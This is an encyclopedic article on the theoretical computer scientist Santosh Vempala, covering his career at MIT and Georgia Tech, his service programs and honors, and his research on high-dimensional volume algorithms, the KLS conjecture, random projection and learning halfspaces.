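# Santosh Vempala: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to Georgia Tech

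## Education, posts and honors

Santosh Vempala is a theoretical computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Most of his research concerns randomized algorithms for problems in high-dimensional geometry, such as estimating the volume of a body in hundreds of dimensions. Readers outside that field are more likely to know Vempala for work on language models. In 2026 Vempala, Adam Kalai and two others published a paper in *Nature* on why those models produce plausible false statements, or hallucinations. In a November 2026 Georgia Tech news article, *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, Vempala describes finding principles behind the dangers of AI as "a key goal of my work now".

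### What a theorist of algorithms does

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Algorithm theorists prove how many steps an algorithm needs and how good its answers are for every possible input. An algorithm is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size. For an input of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes after a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

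A randomized algorithm makes random choices as it runs and is correct, or nearly correct, with high probability. Vempala's work mostly uses random choices for sampling, which means drawing random points from a given probability distribution. Opinion polls also rely on sampling. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has about the same margin of error in a small country as in a large one. In geometry, the hard part is drawing points from the right distribution.

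Estimating the volume of a shape is hard in high dimensions. A dimension is one number in the description of a point, so a medical record with 1,000 measurements is a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Dividing each side of a square into ten parts gives 100 cells to inspect, but doing the same to a cube in 100 dimensions gives 10¹⁰⁰. Random sampling fails too. If points are picked at random from a cube, the share that lands in the largest ball that fits inside is about 79% in two dimensions, 52% in three, one in 400 in ten, and one in 40 million in twenty. A program that estimated the ball's volume from this share would take a very long time to find even one point in the ball. Much of Vempala's research consists of better ways to draw the points.

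### From Delhi to Atlanta

According to his online curriculum vitae, Vempala studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi from 1988 to 1992, earning a B.Tech. and an award for the best undergraduate thesis. From 1993 to 1997 he was a doctoral student in the Algorithms, Combinatorics and Optimization (ACO) program at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His advisor was Avrim Blum, a computer scientist who works on learning theory and approximation. His thesis was titled *Geometric Tools for Algorithms*, a title he used again for a course he taught in 2003.

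Several of the early papers with Blum deal with the k-MST problem (MST stands for minimum spanning tree). Suppose there are n points and a price for each possible link between two of them. The cheapest network that joins all n points is easy to find by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining link that does not close a loop. The k-MST problem is to find the cheapest tree that joins only k of the points, and it is hard because the choice of points is left open. With 100 points and k equal to 50, there are about 10²⁹ possible selections. The simple rule can also go badly wrong, because it may pick cheap links in clusters that lie far apart and are expensive to join.

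No known polynomial-time algorithm always finds the minimum-weight tree of this kind. Theorists therefore look for approximation algorithms, which run in polynomial time and provably return a tree whose weight is within some factor of the minimum. In 1995 Blum, Vempala, Baruch Awerbuch and Yossi Azar improved that factor for k-MST and for a related problem in which a salesman must collect a quota of prizes. The same year Blum, Vempala, Joseph Mitchell and Prasad Chalasani found a constant-factor algorithm for points in the plane, which guarantees a tree whose weight is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum, regardless of k or the number of points. In 1996 Blum, R. Ravi and Vempala found a constant-factor algorithm for the general problem.

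Vempala joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as an instructor in applied mathematics in September 1997. He became an assistant professor in July 1998 and an associate professor in July 2003. According to his CV, he spent his first year as an assistant professor, from July 1998 to June 1999, at the University of California, Berkeley, as a Miller Research Fellow. A Georgia Tech profile dates the Miller award to 1997, possibly because Berkeley chose its fellows the year before they arrived.

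Vempala also made shorter stays at the industrial laboratories IBM Almaden (1996 and 1997), Bell Labs (1998) and Microsoft Research (four different years between 2001 and 2017). Vempala wrote papers with each of the hosts, Prabhakar Raghavan, Mihalis Yannakakis and László Lovász. The collaboration with Lovász, a Hungarian mathematician, produced much of Vempala's work on sampling and volume.

Vempala started as a professor at Georgia Tech in August 2006. An older Georgia Tech biography dates the end of his MIT post to 2006, but the university's more recent profile, *Santosh Vempala*, dates it to 2007. His CV gives July 2007, so the two appointments overlap by about a year. A leave of absence from MIT would explain the overlap, though this is a guess. Two of his doctoral students, Luis Rademacher and Amit Deshpande, received their MIT degrees in 2007, which also fits the later date.

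Vempala's CV lists 142 conference papers, including 59 at STOC or FOCS, the two main general conferences in theoretical computer science. In 2024 he chaired the FOCS program committee, which selects the conference's papers.

### The Algorithms and Randomness Center

Soon after arriving in Atlanta, Vempala led the formation of the Algorithms and Randomness Center (ARC) and became its founding director. Terrazas (2011) reported in *Tetali Takes Over for Vempala as ARC Director* that Vempala described its mission as developing the mathematical theory of algorithms, partly by supporting research directly and partly through contact with applications and other sciences. The center belonged to the College of Computing but drew more than 30 faculty members from computing, engineering and the sciences.

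The center held a colloquium nearly every week, mostly with outside speakers, and paid for postdoctoral researchers and for student research projects chosen by competition. More unusually, it ran a lunch seminar where theorists and scientists from elsewhere on campus looked for problems that interested both. In his CV, Vempala, a founder of the center, credits these lunches with many fruitful collaborations but names none. His publications from those years include work well outside pure theory. For instance, he and the networking researcher Nick Feamster wrote papers on filtering spam by the behavior of senders and on internet routing that recovers quickly when a link fails, though it is unclear whether either project began at the lunches.

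Vempala gave up the directorship in April 2011, when the mathematician Prasad Tetali took over. In 2014, Georgia Tech chose Dana Randall to succeed Tetali, and *New Director Appointed for Algorithms and Randomness Center* (2016) announced Eric Vigoda as the next head. By 2021 the director was Mohit Singh, an optimization researcher, according to Georgia Tech's notice of his tenure.

Mohit Singh may still be the director of ARC. His Georgia Tech faculty profile, which includes papers from 2025, lists him as director, but university web pages often keep outdated titles. Vempala handed the directorship to Tetali in 2011, yet when Georgia Tech congratulated Vempala on an award more than a decade later, it praised "his directorship" of ARC as if it were current.

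A Georgia Tech article on Singh's appointment describes an example of the problems the center's members study. Software often compresses images by representing each with far fewer numbers. The average loss is small, but Singh's students found that most of the degraded images were of women. *The Price of Fair PCA*, a 2018 paper by Singh, Vempala and three coauthors, studies how to compress images so that the loss is about equal for pictures of women and men. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard compression method.

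### Computing for Good

In 2008 Vempala started Computing for Good (C4G), a service program built around a project course. Teams of students work with an outside partner on a need in health, shelter, education or a similar area, and try to have something in use by the end of the course. Some continue the work as a master's thesis or project. Vempala's teaching record lists the course eight times, most recently each spring from 2022 to 2026. Other faculty have also taken part.

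Two of the health systems are described in refereed papers. In 2009, Vempala and four coauthors described the design and deployment of a blood-safety monitoring system at ICTD, a conference on information technology and development. At the same conference in 2016, he and four coauthors presented C4G BLIS (Basic Laboratory Information System) and its repeated redesign with users in places with few resources. Such software tracks specimens, tests and results, which many small laboratories record in paper logbooks. Two of the 2016 coauthors, Naomi Chopra and Aishwarya Rajagopal, had been Vempala's master's students, which matches the program's description of projects continuing after the course. A 2019 paper on redesigning the system for the Global South won the best-paper award at Kaleidoscope, a conference of the International Telecommunication Union.

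Vempala, who founded the program, counts nearly 20 of its projects as currently in use in his CV, from Atlanta to India and sub-Saharan Africa. The CV does not list the sites or users, and the number of projects in use does not show how much good each one does.

### Honors

Vempala won his first major award, the Machtey Prize for the best student paper at FOCS, in 1997, at the end of his doctorate. His paper at FOCS that year was on learning intersections of halfspaces. He received a Sloan Research Fellowship, for early-career scientists, in 2002 and a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2005. These dates come from his CV; Georgia Tech's biographies mention the Sloan and Guggenheim awards without years.

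The Association for Computing Machinery named Vempala a fellow in 2015 "for contributions to algorithms for convex sets and probability distributions". The American Mathematical Society included him in its 2022 class of fellows, citing his work on randomized algorithms, high-dimensional geometry and numerical linear algebra, as well as his service to the profession.

In 2024 Vempala and a former student, Ben Cousins, received the Fulkerson Prize for a faster algorithm for computing volume. The American Mathematical Society and the Mathematical Optimization Society jointly award the prize for papers in discrete mathematics. *Fulkerson Prize* (2024), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, says they give at most three awards every three years, worth $1,500 each. Georgia Tech's *Research Duo Awarded the Fulkerson Prize* (2024) notes that Ravi Kannan, Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze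 won it in 1991 for the first theoretically efficient way to approximate the volume of a convex body. Vempala has written papers with both Kannan and Frieze.

The Simons Foundation's *Simons Investigators* page lists Vempala in the class of 2023, and the CV dates the appointment from 2024 because the term began on January 1 of that year. According to Georgia Tech's *Professor Named Simons Investigator*, the award pays $150,000 a year for five years and is not tied to any one project. The foundation's citation credits Vempala with "fundamental advances in the theory of algorithms", many of them the first polynomial-time algorithms for their problems. It also mentions an attempt to build a rigorous theory of how the brain computes, starting from neurons and synapses. It ends with open questions, including whether an algorithm can compute the volume of a polytope (a body with flat faces) in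 polynomial time without randomness, and whether people or AI will find the answers.

Daniel Spielman, a Yale professor and former colleague who had nominated Vempala, told Georgia Tech that Vempala's work over the preceding decade had been "particularly amazing". He singled out convex geometry, numerical linear algebra and learning theory, which are largely the areas that the American Mathematical Society had cited.

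Vempala's most recent honor came in 2026, when the Board of Regents, which governs Georgia's public universities, appointed him a Regents' Professor. According to Georgia Tech's *Veteran CS Professor Receives Regents’ Appointment*, the appointment recognizes his sustained contributions to the field, to students and to the wider research and education communities.

### Present posts and students

Vempala's main appointment is in the School of Computer Science, where he has held the Frederick Storey chair since 2016. He is an adjunct professor in mathematics and in industrial and systems engineering. He has directed Georgia Tech's interdisciplinary PhD program in Algorithms, Combinatorics and Optimization since August 2021, according to his CV, or since 2022, according to the university's notice of the Regents' appointment. He trained in the program of the same name at Carnegie Mellon, the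 only other university that offers an interdisciplinary graduate degree with that name.

The CV lists 21 people who completed doctorates under Vempala, six at MIT and 15 at Georgia Tech. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Santosh S. Vempala* page lists 17, omitting the four who finished in 2025 and 2026. Cousins, who graduated in 2017 with a thesis on high-dimensional sampling and integration, shared the Fulkerson Prize. Daniel Dadush, now at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, won the Tucker Prize for a 2012 thesis that covered integer programming and ways of estimating volume without randomness. Rademacher went on to the University of California, Davis, and Karthekeyan Chandrasekaran to the University of Illinois. Kalai worked with Vempala as a postdoctoral researcher, not a doctoral student, from 2001 to 2003, two decades before their first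 paper on hallucination.

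## Proofs about sampling and volume in high dimensions

Vempala's best-known results in geometry concern the volume of a convex body, a bounded solid shape that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This definition includes balls and cubes but excludes rings and dumbbells. In the general version of the problem, the algorithm has no formula for the body and can only test whether individual points lie inside it. Theorists call the source of the answers a membership oracle, and they measure an algorithm's efficiency mainly by the number of these tests.

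The algorithm also takes as input a few facts about the body, such as one point inside it and the radius of a ball around that point that fits inside the body. In *Gaussian Cooling and O\*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume*, Cousins and Vempala (2014) require the volume estimate to be within a chosen relative error ε with probability at least 3/4. Running the algorithm enough times and taking the median estimate makes the probability of failure as small as desired.

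No algorithm can efficiently estimate the volume of a high-dimensional convex body without random choices. Suppose an algorithm asks whether each of m points in a ball of radius 1 lies in the body, and every answer is yes. The body could be the whole ball or just the smallest convex shape that contains the m points. György Elekes proved in 1986 that the smaller shape fills at most m/2ⁿ of the ball in n dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a billion yes answers fit two bodies whose volumes differ by a factor of at least 10²¹. Random questions avoid this problem because no one can design a misleading body around questions that the algorithm has not yet chosen.

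The obvious randomized method fails in high dimensions, though. It scatters points in a cube around the body and counts how many land inside, but almost none do. For a ball in 20 dimensions, an estimate with a typical error of 10% would need about 4 billion points. In 100 dimensions, only about one point in 10⁷⁰ would land in the ball.

### A chain of bodies

In 1989 Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found the first polynomial-time method. They replaced one hopeless comparison with many easy ones.

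Random sampling can estimate the volume of a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, as if it were unknown, by starting with a ball of radius 1 inside the cube, whose volume is given by a formula. Each step enlarges the ball's radius by about 3.5% and keeps only the part inside the cube. Enlarging a 20-dimensional body by 3.5% in every direction doubles its volume, so the new body has at most twice the volume of the old one. A random point from the new body therefore lands in the old one at least half the time, and a modest sample gives a good estimate of the ratio of their volumes. After 44 steps the ball contains the whole cube, and multiplying the original ball's volume by the 44 estimated ratios gives an estimate of the cube's volume. This takes about 200,000 random points for a typical error of 10%, compared with 4 billion for sampling the cube directly and counting the points that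 land in the original ball.

The algorithm uses a random walk to draw random points from each body. In one version, the ball walk, the algorithm picks a random point within a small fixed distance of its current position. It moves there if the point is inside the body and otherwise stays put. After enough steps, the position is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the body, regardless of where the walk began. Proving that a polynomial number of steps is enough was the hardest part of the 1989 result.

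That first algorithm needed about n²³ questions, or 10⁴⁶ for n = 100. A series of papers had lowered the exponent to 5 by 1997, according to the history in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020). The 1997 algorithm, by Kannan, Lovász and Miklós Simonovits, used about n bodies, n random points for each, and n³ steps of the walk for each point.

### Annealing and Gaussian cooling

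Lovász and Vempala reached a bound of O*(n⁴) in 2003, where the star means that logarithmic factors and the dependence on the allowed error are left out. They still used a chain, but built it from probability densities instead of bodies. The first density is concentrated around a point deep inside the body, each later one is a little flatter, and the last is uniform. The technique is called simulated annealing, after the way metallurgists treat metal by changing its temperature gradually.

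The method works because consecutive functions overlap heavily. For each consecutive pair f and g, the algorithm draws points according to f and averages g/f over them to estimate the ratio of their integrals. The product of these ratios gives the volume. Lovász and Vempala used exponential functions and showed that about √n of them are enough, with about √n points for each. At n³ steps per point, the total is √n · √n · n³ = n⁴ steps.

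All the densities in the chain are log-concave, meaning that their logarithms are concave functions. Such a density has no valley between two high points. The uniform distribution on a convex body is log-concave, as are Gaussian and exponential distributions, so theorems about log-concave distributions cover every stage of the chain.

Cousins and Vempala reached O*(n³) in 2015 for bodies that are not too elongated, and later received the Fulkerson Prize for this result. Their method, Gaussian cooling, uses bell-shaped Gaussian densities that, despite the name, spread out as the algorithm proceeds. The first has variance 1/(4n), so nearly all of it lies inside the unit ball, and the last is wide enough to be almost uniform over the body.

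The algorithm saves time by increasing the variance faster as it proceeds. Until the variance σ² reaches 1, each stage multiplies it by 1 + 1/n. After that, the factor is roughly 1 + σ²/n. In 100 dimensions, doubling the variance takes dozens of stages when it is near 1 but only about two when it is near 50. Wider Gaussians take longer to sample, at about σ²n² steps per point, but each doubling needs only about n/σ² stages with a few points each, so the total per doubling stays at about n³ steps. The main technical step was to prove that the estimated ratios stay accurate with these larger jumps.

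The bound applies to a well-rounded body, meaning one that contains a ball of radius 1 and whose points have an average squared distance from the ball's center of at most a constant multiple of n. The cube with sides of length 2 is well-rounded, with an average of n/3. Stretching one side of a 100-dimensional cube from 2 to 200 raises the average from 33 to more than 3,000, and a family of boxes stretched in this way as n grows is not well-rounded. Any convex body becomes well-rounded after suitable stretching and squeezing, but an algorithm that can only query single points has to find the right directions, and the best method known in 2015 took O*(n⁴) queries. The total number of queries for an arbitrary convex body therefore stayed at n⁴.

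### Bottlenecks and the KLS conjecture

To go further, researchers needed to know how quickly a random walk spreads through a convex body. A walk is slow when the space has a bottleneck. In a dumbbell, for instance, a walk that starts in one end can take a long time to reach the other through the narrow bar. Convex bodies cannot be shaped like dumbbells, but subtler bottlenecks are hard to rule out in high dimensions.

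The KLS constant, written ψ, measures how severe the bottlenecks in a log-concave distribution can be. It is defined for distributions in isotropic position, which have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Each flat or curved surface that divides the space in two gives a ratio of the smaller part's probability to the total density along the surface. A large ratio means that a lot of probability lies behind a small opening. ψ is the largest ratio that any cut of any isotropic log-concave distribution in n dimensions can produce. For a standard Gaussian, the worst cut is a flat one through the center, which gives 0.5/0.4, or about 1.25, in every dimension.

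In 1995 Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that flat cuts are the worst bottlenecks, up to a factor that does not depend on the dimension. Flat cuts of a standardized log-concave distribution cannot be severe bottlenecks, so the conjecture amounts to saying that ψ stays below some fixed number for all n.

A bound on ψ gives a bound on the running time of the ball walk, which uses steps of length about 1/√n. A random step of that length moves only about 1/n in any particular direction, so only points within about 1/n of a surface are likely to cross it in one step. The chance of leaving the smaller part in one step is therefore at least about 1/(nψ). The time a walk needs to spread out grows at most as the inverse square of that chance, which gives n²ψ² steps. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits could prove only that ψ is at most of order √n, which is why the algorithms of 1997 and 2003 needed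 n³ steps per point. If ψ were constant, n² steps would be enough.

In a 2015 conference paper whose title begins "Bypassing KLS", Cousins and Vempala avoided relying on the conjecture by proving its analogue for a Gaussian restricted to a convex body, where the Gaussian prevents bad bottlenecks.

### Stochastic localization

Vempala also worked on the conjecture directly. In 2017, he and Yin Tat Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, proved that ψ is at most of order n^(1/4). The *Annals of Mathematics* published the work in 2024. Their proof uses stochastic localization, which the mathematician Ronen Eldan had introduced a few years earlier. Kook and Vempala (2025), in *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities*, trace the method to a 1993 technique of Lovász and Simonovits, which repeatedly cuts a high-dimensional problem in two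 until what remains is nearly one-dimensional. Eldan's version replaces the sharp cuts with a gradual random process.

The proof starts with a log-concave density p(x) and, at time t, multiplies it by exp(c·x − t|x|²/2), rescaling to keep the total probability at 1. The vector c moves randomly so that the density, averaged over all random paths, always equals p. As t grows, the quadratic term makes the density more like a narrow Gaussian. Theorists already knew that such densities have no severe bottlenecks. At time t, the total density over any surface that splits the distribution into two sizable parts is at least about √t.

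A surface that cuts the original distribution in half starts with equal probability on each side, and these shares drift randomly as the process runs. If both sides still hold a sizable share at time t, the total density on the surface is at least of order √t. Averaging over the random paths recovers p, so the same holds under p, and ψ is at most of order 1/√t. Showing that the shares stay away from 0 and 1 for longer therefore gives a better bound.

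The speed of the drift depends on how far the density spreads in its widest direction. Lee and Vempala bounded this spread up to t of about 1/√n, which gives ψ of order n^(1/4). The ball walk then needs about n^2.5 steps per point instead of n³.

This did not immediately make volume computation faster, because the n^2.5 bound holds only for a body in isotropic position and only from a warm start, meaning a random starting point whose distribution is already close to the target. Finding the first random point still took n^4 questions.

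Jia, Laddha, Lee and Vempala removed this obstacle in 2020. Their algorithm starts with the part of the body inside a small ball and puts that part in isotropic position. It then doubles the ball's radius and repeats. When one part is in isotropic position, the next is already well-rounded, so Gaussian cooling can supply random points. A small sample is enough to find the directions in which the new part is too long, and the algorithm then stretches the part in all other directions. Early rounds use few points, each of which is slow to draw. As the body becomes rounder, points become faster to draw, so the algorithm can use more of them while the total work per round stays about the same. Once the whole body is round, Gaussian cooling computes its volume.

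The total is O*(n³ψ²). With ψ of order n^(1/4), this came to n^3.5, the first improvement for general convex bodies since 2003. A proof of the KLS conjecture would reduce it to n³. Jia and colleagues wrote that beyond this, "no further improvement is in sight for the general setting".

### The conjecture becomes a theorem

Progress on ψ sped up soon afterwards. In 2021 the statistician Yuansi Chen used stochastic localization to show that ψ grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 2022 Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec lowered the bound to (log n)⁵, and Arun Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala lowered it to (log n)^3.2226. Klartag lowered it to √(log n) in 2023, which was still the best bound when Kook and Vempala wrote their survey at the end of 2025.

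In July, Letwin (2026) lowered the bound to (log n)^(1/4) in *The KLS Constant is O(log^{1/4} n)*. The last steps followed in October, and Vempala is not an author of any of them. On October 1, Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang posted the first version of *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (2026). According to Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, that version proved a slightly weaker bound than its title states, proportional to 4^(log\* n), where log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. For n equal to a million, log\* n is only 3.

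Song and Zhang's second version, dated October 4, has the constant bound. At about the same time, *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) eliminated the last dependence on n, starting from a criterion in Song and Zhang's first version. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found a third proof.

According to *A note on slicing* (2026), all three proofs bound the cumulants of a log-concave distribution, a sequence of quantities that describe its shape. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance and the third reflects asymmetry. Letwin's result depends on a bound for the third. Song and Zhang's criterion shows, roughly, that suitable bounds on the cumulants of every order are enough to bound ψ. Bizeul and colleagues prove such bounds by working up one order at a time, using stochastic localization at each step.

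AI played a large part in this work. Letwin reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro pointed out a special case of a key theorem and wrote all the regularity arguments in the appendix. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe long exchanges with several models, in which they proposed the central idea of one argument and AI helped develop it. Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas in their paper, apart from one construction they suggested themselves, and say their own role was mostly to understand the proofs and improve the exposition. Their opening sentence says that the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools", given the recent progress in the field.

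The final proof changes the complexity of computing volumes less than its fame suggests. Substituting each bound on ψ into n³ψ² gives the complexity bounds below, which omit other logarithmic factors.

| Bound on ψ, up to a constant | Authors and year | n³ψ² |
|---|---|---|
| √n | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits, 1995 | n⁴ |
| n^(1/4) | Lee and Vempala, 2017 | n^3.5 |
| (log n)⁵ | Klartag and Lehec, 2022 | n³(log n)¹⁰ |
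| (log n)^3.2226 | Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala, 2022 | n³(log n)^6.45 |
| √(log n) | Klartag, 2023 | n³ log n |
| (log n)^(1/4) | Letwin, 2026 | n³√(log n) |
| constant | Song and Zhang; Bizeul and colleagues; Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026 | n³ |

O* notation ignores logarithmic factors, so the volume bound had already reached O*(n³) in 2022. The 2026 proofs removed the last logarithmic factors that came from ψ, but the algorithm has others. The computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck made a similar point about Chen's result in Quanta Magazine's *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021), saying that for applications in computer science "you don't need the full conjecture to get the full impact".

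The October papers make only modest claims on this subject. Bizeul and colleagues mention volume computation in their introduction as background to the conjecture. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan note that bounds on ψ affect the complexity of volume algorithms and cite the paper by Jia and colleagues, but do not give a new running time there. In a Microsoft Research blog post (2026), Zhang presents the result as removing an obstacle to understanding the efficiency of randomized algorithms, which is more cautious than saying it makes them faster.

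### Guarantees and running times

A bound such as O*(n³) holds for every convex body, however awkward. It describes how the number of questions grows with the dimension. Doubling the dimension multiplies that number by about 8, compared with 16 under an n⁴ bound. The bound does not give the time for any particular body, because the notation also hides constant factors, which can be enormous.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the Poincaré constant, which is closely related to the KLS constant ψ, is at most 25. Together with a known inequality between the two constants, which Letwin quotes, this implies that ψ is below 9 in every dimension.

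The constants in the algorithms are very large. In the version of Gaussian cooling that Cousins and Vempala wrote out for their proof, each stage takes at least 10¹⁶ · n² steps of the random walk, times a logarithmic factor, where n is the dimension. In 100 dimensions that is at least 10²⁰ steps, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Nobody believes the walk needs that many. They chose constants that make the proof work, and a tighter analysis would lower them.

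Cousins and Vempala designed a separate program for practical use, described in *A Practical Volume Algorithm* (2016). It uses the same general approach but stops sampling when statistical tests suggest that the estimates have settled, instead of running for the number of steps used in the proof. This makes polytopes in a hundred or more dimensions manageable on an ordinary computer. However, the theorem no longer guarantees the answer's accuracy, since the estimates can also appear settled when an undetected bottleneck keeps the random walk in one part of the polytope.

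More recently, Vempala and his doctoral student Yunbum Kook proved guarantees for sampling from arbitrary log-concave distributions, for which the known bounds had been weaker than those for convex bodies. Their 2025 paper *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion* reduced the complexity of sampling and integrating general log-concave functions to the best known for the uniform distribution on a convex body. Their sampler alternates between adding Gaussian noise to the current point and drawing a new point from the target distribution conditioned on the noisy one.

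## Proofs about random projection, matrices and learning

Vempala's volume algorithms draw random points from a high-dimensional body. He has also used randomness to shrink data before an algorithm processes it, either by reducing the number of dimensions or by keeping only a few rows of a large table. Many of these results concern machine learning, in which a program infers a rule from labeled examples.

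### Random projection

A random projection is a random linear map from a high-dimensional space to one with far fewer dimensions. A simple version computes each new coordinate by giving every old coordinate a random plus or minus sign and adding them up. With k new coordinates, dividing each sum by √k preserves squared lengths on average. The algorithm picks the signs without looking at the data and uses the same ones for every point.

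A single new coordinate gives a poor estimate of the distance between two points, but the errors mostly cancel over many coordinates. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that n points need only about log n new coordinates to roughly preserve all the distances between them, however many coordinates they had before. Computer scientists call this the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma because it was Lemma 1 in a paper about extending functions, according to lecture notes from Dartmouth.

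Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give an explicit bound. For any n points there is a map into k dimensions that multiplies every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For 10,000 points and ε = 0.2, the numerator is 36.84 and the denominator is 0.01733, so 2,126 dimensions are enough. Every squared distance then changes by at most 20%, and every distance by at most about 11%. The number of dimensions needed is the same whether the points started with 5,000 coordinates or 5 billion. Squaring the number of points, to 100 million, only doubles it.

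Dasgupta and Gupta consider one pair of points at a time. Projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace gives a length with the same distribution as projecting a random unit vector onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace. They therefore study the first k coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions. The sum of the squares of these coordinates averages k/d and is rarely far from it. For n = 10,000 points and k = 2,126, the chance that a given pair's squared distance changes by more than 20% is at most 2/n², or one in 50 million.

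Since 10,000 points form almost 50 million pairs, this guarantees only a one in 10,000 chance that a single projection preserves all of them. That still proves that a good map exists, and an algorithm can keep trying random projections until it finds one. By the same calculation, with 3,189 dimensions the chance of failure is below one in 10,000.

Vempala's 2004 book *The Random Projection Method* brought together uses of the technique in optimization, learning and information retrieval. In his thesis, *Geometric Tools for Algorithms* (Vempala 1997), he had already applied it to latent semantic indexing, a document search method that looks for the main patterns in a table of which words occur in which documents. He showed that applying a random projection to the table first greatly reduces the computation needed, with little loss of accuracy.

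### Learning with a wide margin

A halfspace consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary. As a classifier, it labels each point by which side of the boundary it is on. For example, a bank uses a halfspace if it gives each item on a loan application a weight, adds up the weighted items and approves every application whose total exceeds a threshold.

If the boundary passes through the origin, a unit vector w perpendicular to it describes the halfspace, and the label of a point x is the sign of w·x. The halfspace separates a set of examples with margin γ if it labels all of them correctly and |w·x|/|x| is at least γ for each. A margin of 0.1 means every example's distance from the boundary is at least a tenth of its distance from the origin. This is a strong condition in high dimensions, because the ratio for a random point in a million dimensions is typically about 0.001.

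Vempala and the psychologist Rosa Arriaga showed in 1999 that examples separated by a wide margin stay separated after random projection. Suppose a halfspace with normal vector w separates m examples with margin γ, and both the examples and w are projected to d dimensions. The projection roughly preserves distances, and therefore angles. If d is a large enough multiple of (log m)/γ², the cosine of the angle between w and any example changes by at most γ/2. A positive example whose cosine was at least γ still has a cosine of at least γ/2, so it stays on the positive side. The same argument applies to negative examples, so the projected data have a margin of at least γ/2.

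The learning algorithm is not given w, but it can use a standard method to find a halfspace that separates the projected points, as long as one exists. It then classifies new points by projecting them in the same way. If a small fraction ε of points may end up on the wrong side, d no longer has to grow with m and only has to be about log(1/ε)/γ², for a fixed chance of failure.

The number of examples needed to learn a halfspace is roughly proportional to the dimension, so after random projection it depends on the margin and the error but not on the original number of attributes. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the projected dimension, d. In *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, Arriaga and Vempala (2006) call the number of examples constant, treating the margin and error as fixed. They also cite psychological studies in which people learned more robust concepts more easily, though this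 is an analogy and not part of the proof.

Theorists already knew that a wide margin makes learning a halfspace easy. The perceptron algorithm, from the 1950s, starts with w = 0 and corrects w after each mistake by adding or subtracting the misclassified example, scaled to length 1. By a classic theorem, it makes at most 1/γ² mistakes when the margin is γ, in any number of dimensions, so at most 100 for a margin of 0.1. Random projection explains why the number of dimensions does not matter, and it speeds up algorithms that are slow in high dimensions. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, credits Arriaga and Vempala with first proposing such projections for learning.

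### Noisy labels and several halfspaces

A halfspace can also classify data perfectly with a tiny margin. Vempala's thesis gives an example with yes-or-no attributes: label the data point positive if the first attribute is present, otherwise negative if the second is present, otherwise positive if the third is present, and so on. Each attribute's weight has to exceed the combined weight of all later attributes that favor the opposite label, so the weights grow exponentially and the perceptron can take exponential time. If every label is correct, linear programming still finds a separating halfspace in polynomial time. If some labels are wrong, there may be no separating halfspace, and finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general.

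In 1996 Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala found a polynomial-time algorithm for learning halfspaces from data with random label errors. They assumed that a halfspace determines the true labels and that noise flips each label independently with the same probability, below one half. They did not need to assume anything about the margin or the distribution of the points, except that coordinates have a limited number of digits.

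Their algorithm begins by removing outliers. A point counts as an outlier if, in some direction, its squared distance from the origin is more than β times the average for the data. The algorithm rescales the data so that this average is 1 in every direction, discards the points that are now far from the origin, and repeats if outliers remain. Discarding points can create new outliers, but the process stops before it uses up most of the data. In the proof, each round that leaves outliers at least doubles the volume of an associated ellipsoid, and the limited precision of the coordinates bounds that volume.

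Without outliers, a reasonable share of the points lie some distance from any flat boundary through the origin. A modified perceptron can then find a halfspace whose errors all lie close to its boundary. The algorithm accepts the halfspace's labels for points far from the boundary, marks the rest "don't know" and runs again on those. Its final classifier is a list of halfspaces to try in order. Edith Cohen later showed how to learn a single halfspace instead.

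To cope with wrong labels, the algorithm adjusts its halfspace using averages over many examples instead of single ones. If noise flips 20% of the labels (coded as +1 and −1), an average that depends on them shrinks to 60% of its true value, because the 20% that are wrong cancel another 20% that are right. The algorithm can correct for this shrinkage, but it could not if the errors were concentrated among the hardest cases, as they often are in practice.

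The proof allows β to be as large as a multiple of n⁷ in n dimensions, a bound far too weak to be useful. Vempala therefore also tried the method on measurements from 569 benign and malignant breast tumors. The perceptron's best halfspace classified 79% of them correctly. When the perceptron was trained on only the 364 cases left after outlier removal with β = 5, it classified 91% of all 569 correctly. However, the outlier removal had discarded more than a third of the data, and the test included the training cases. Vempala wrote that the experiments were "not in any way conclusive".

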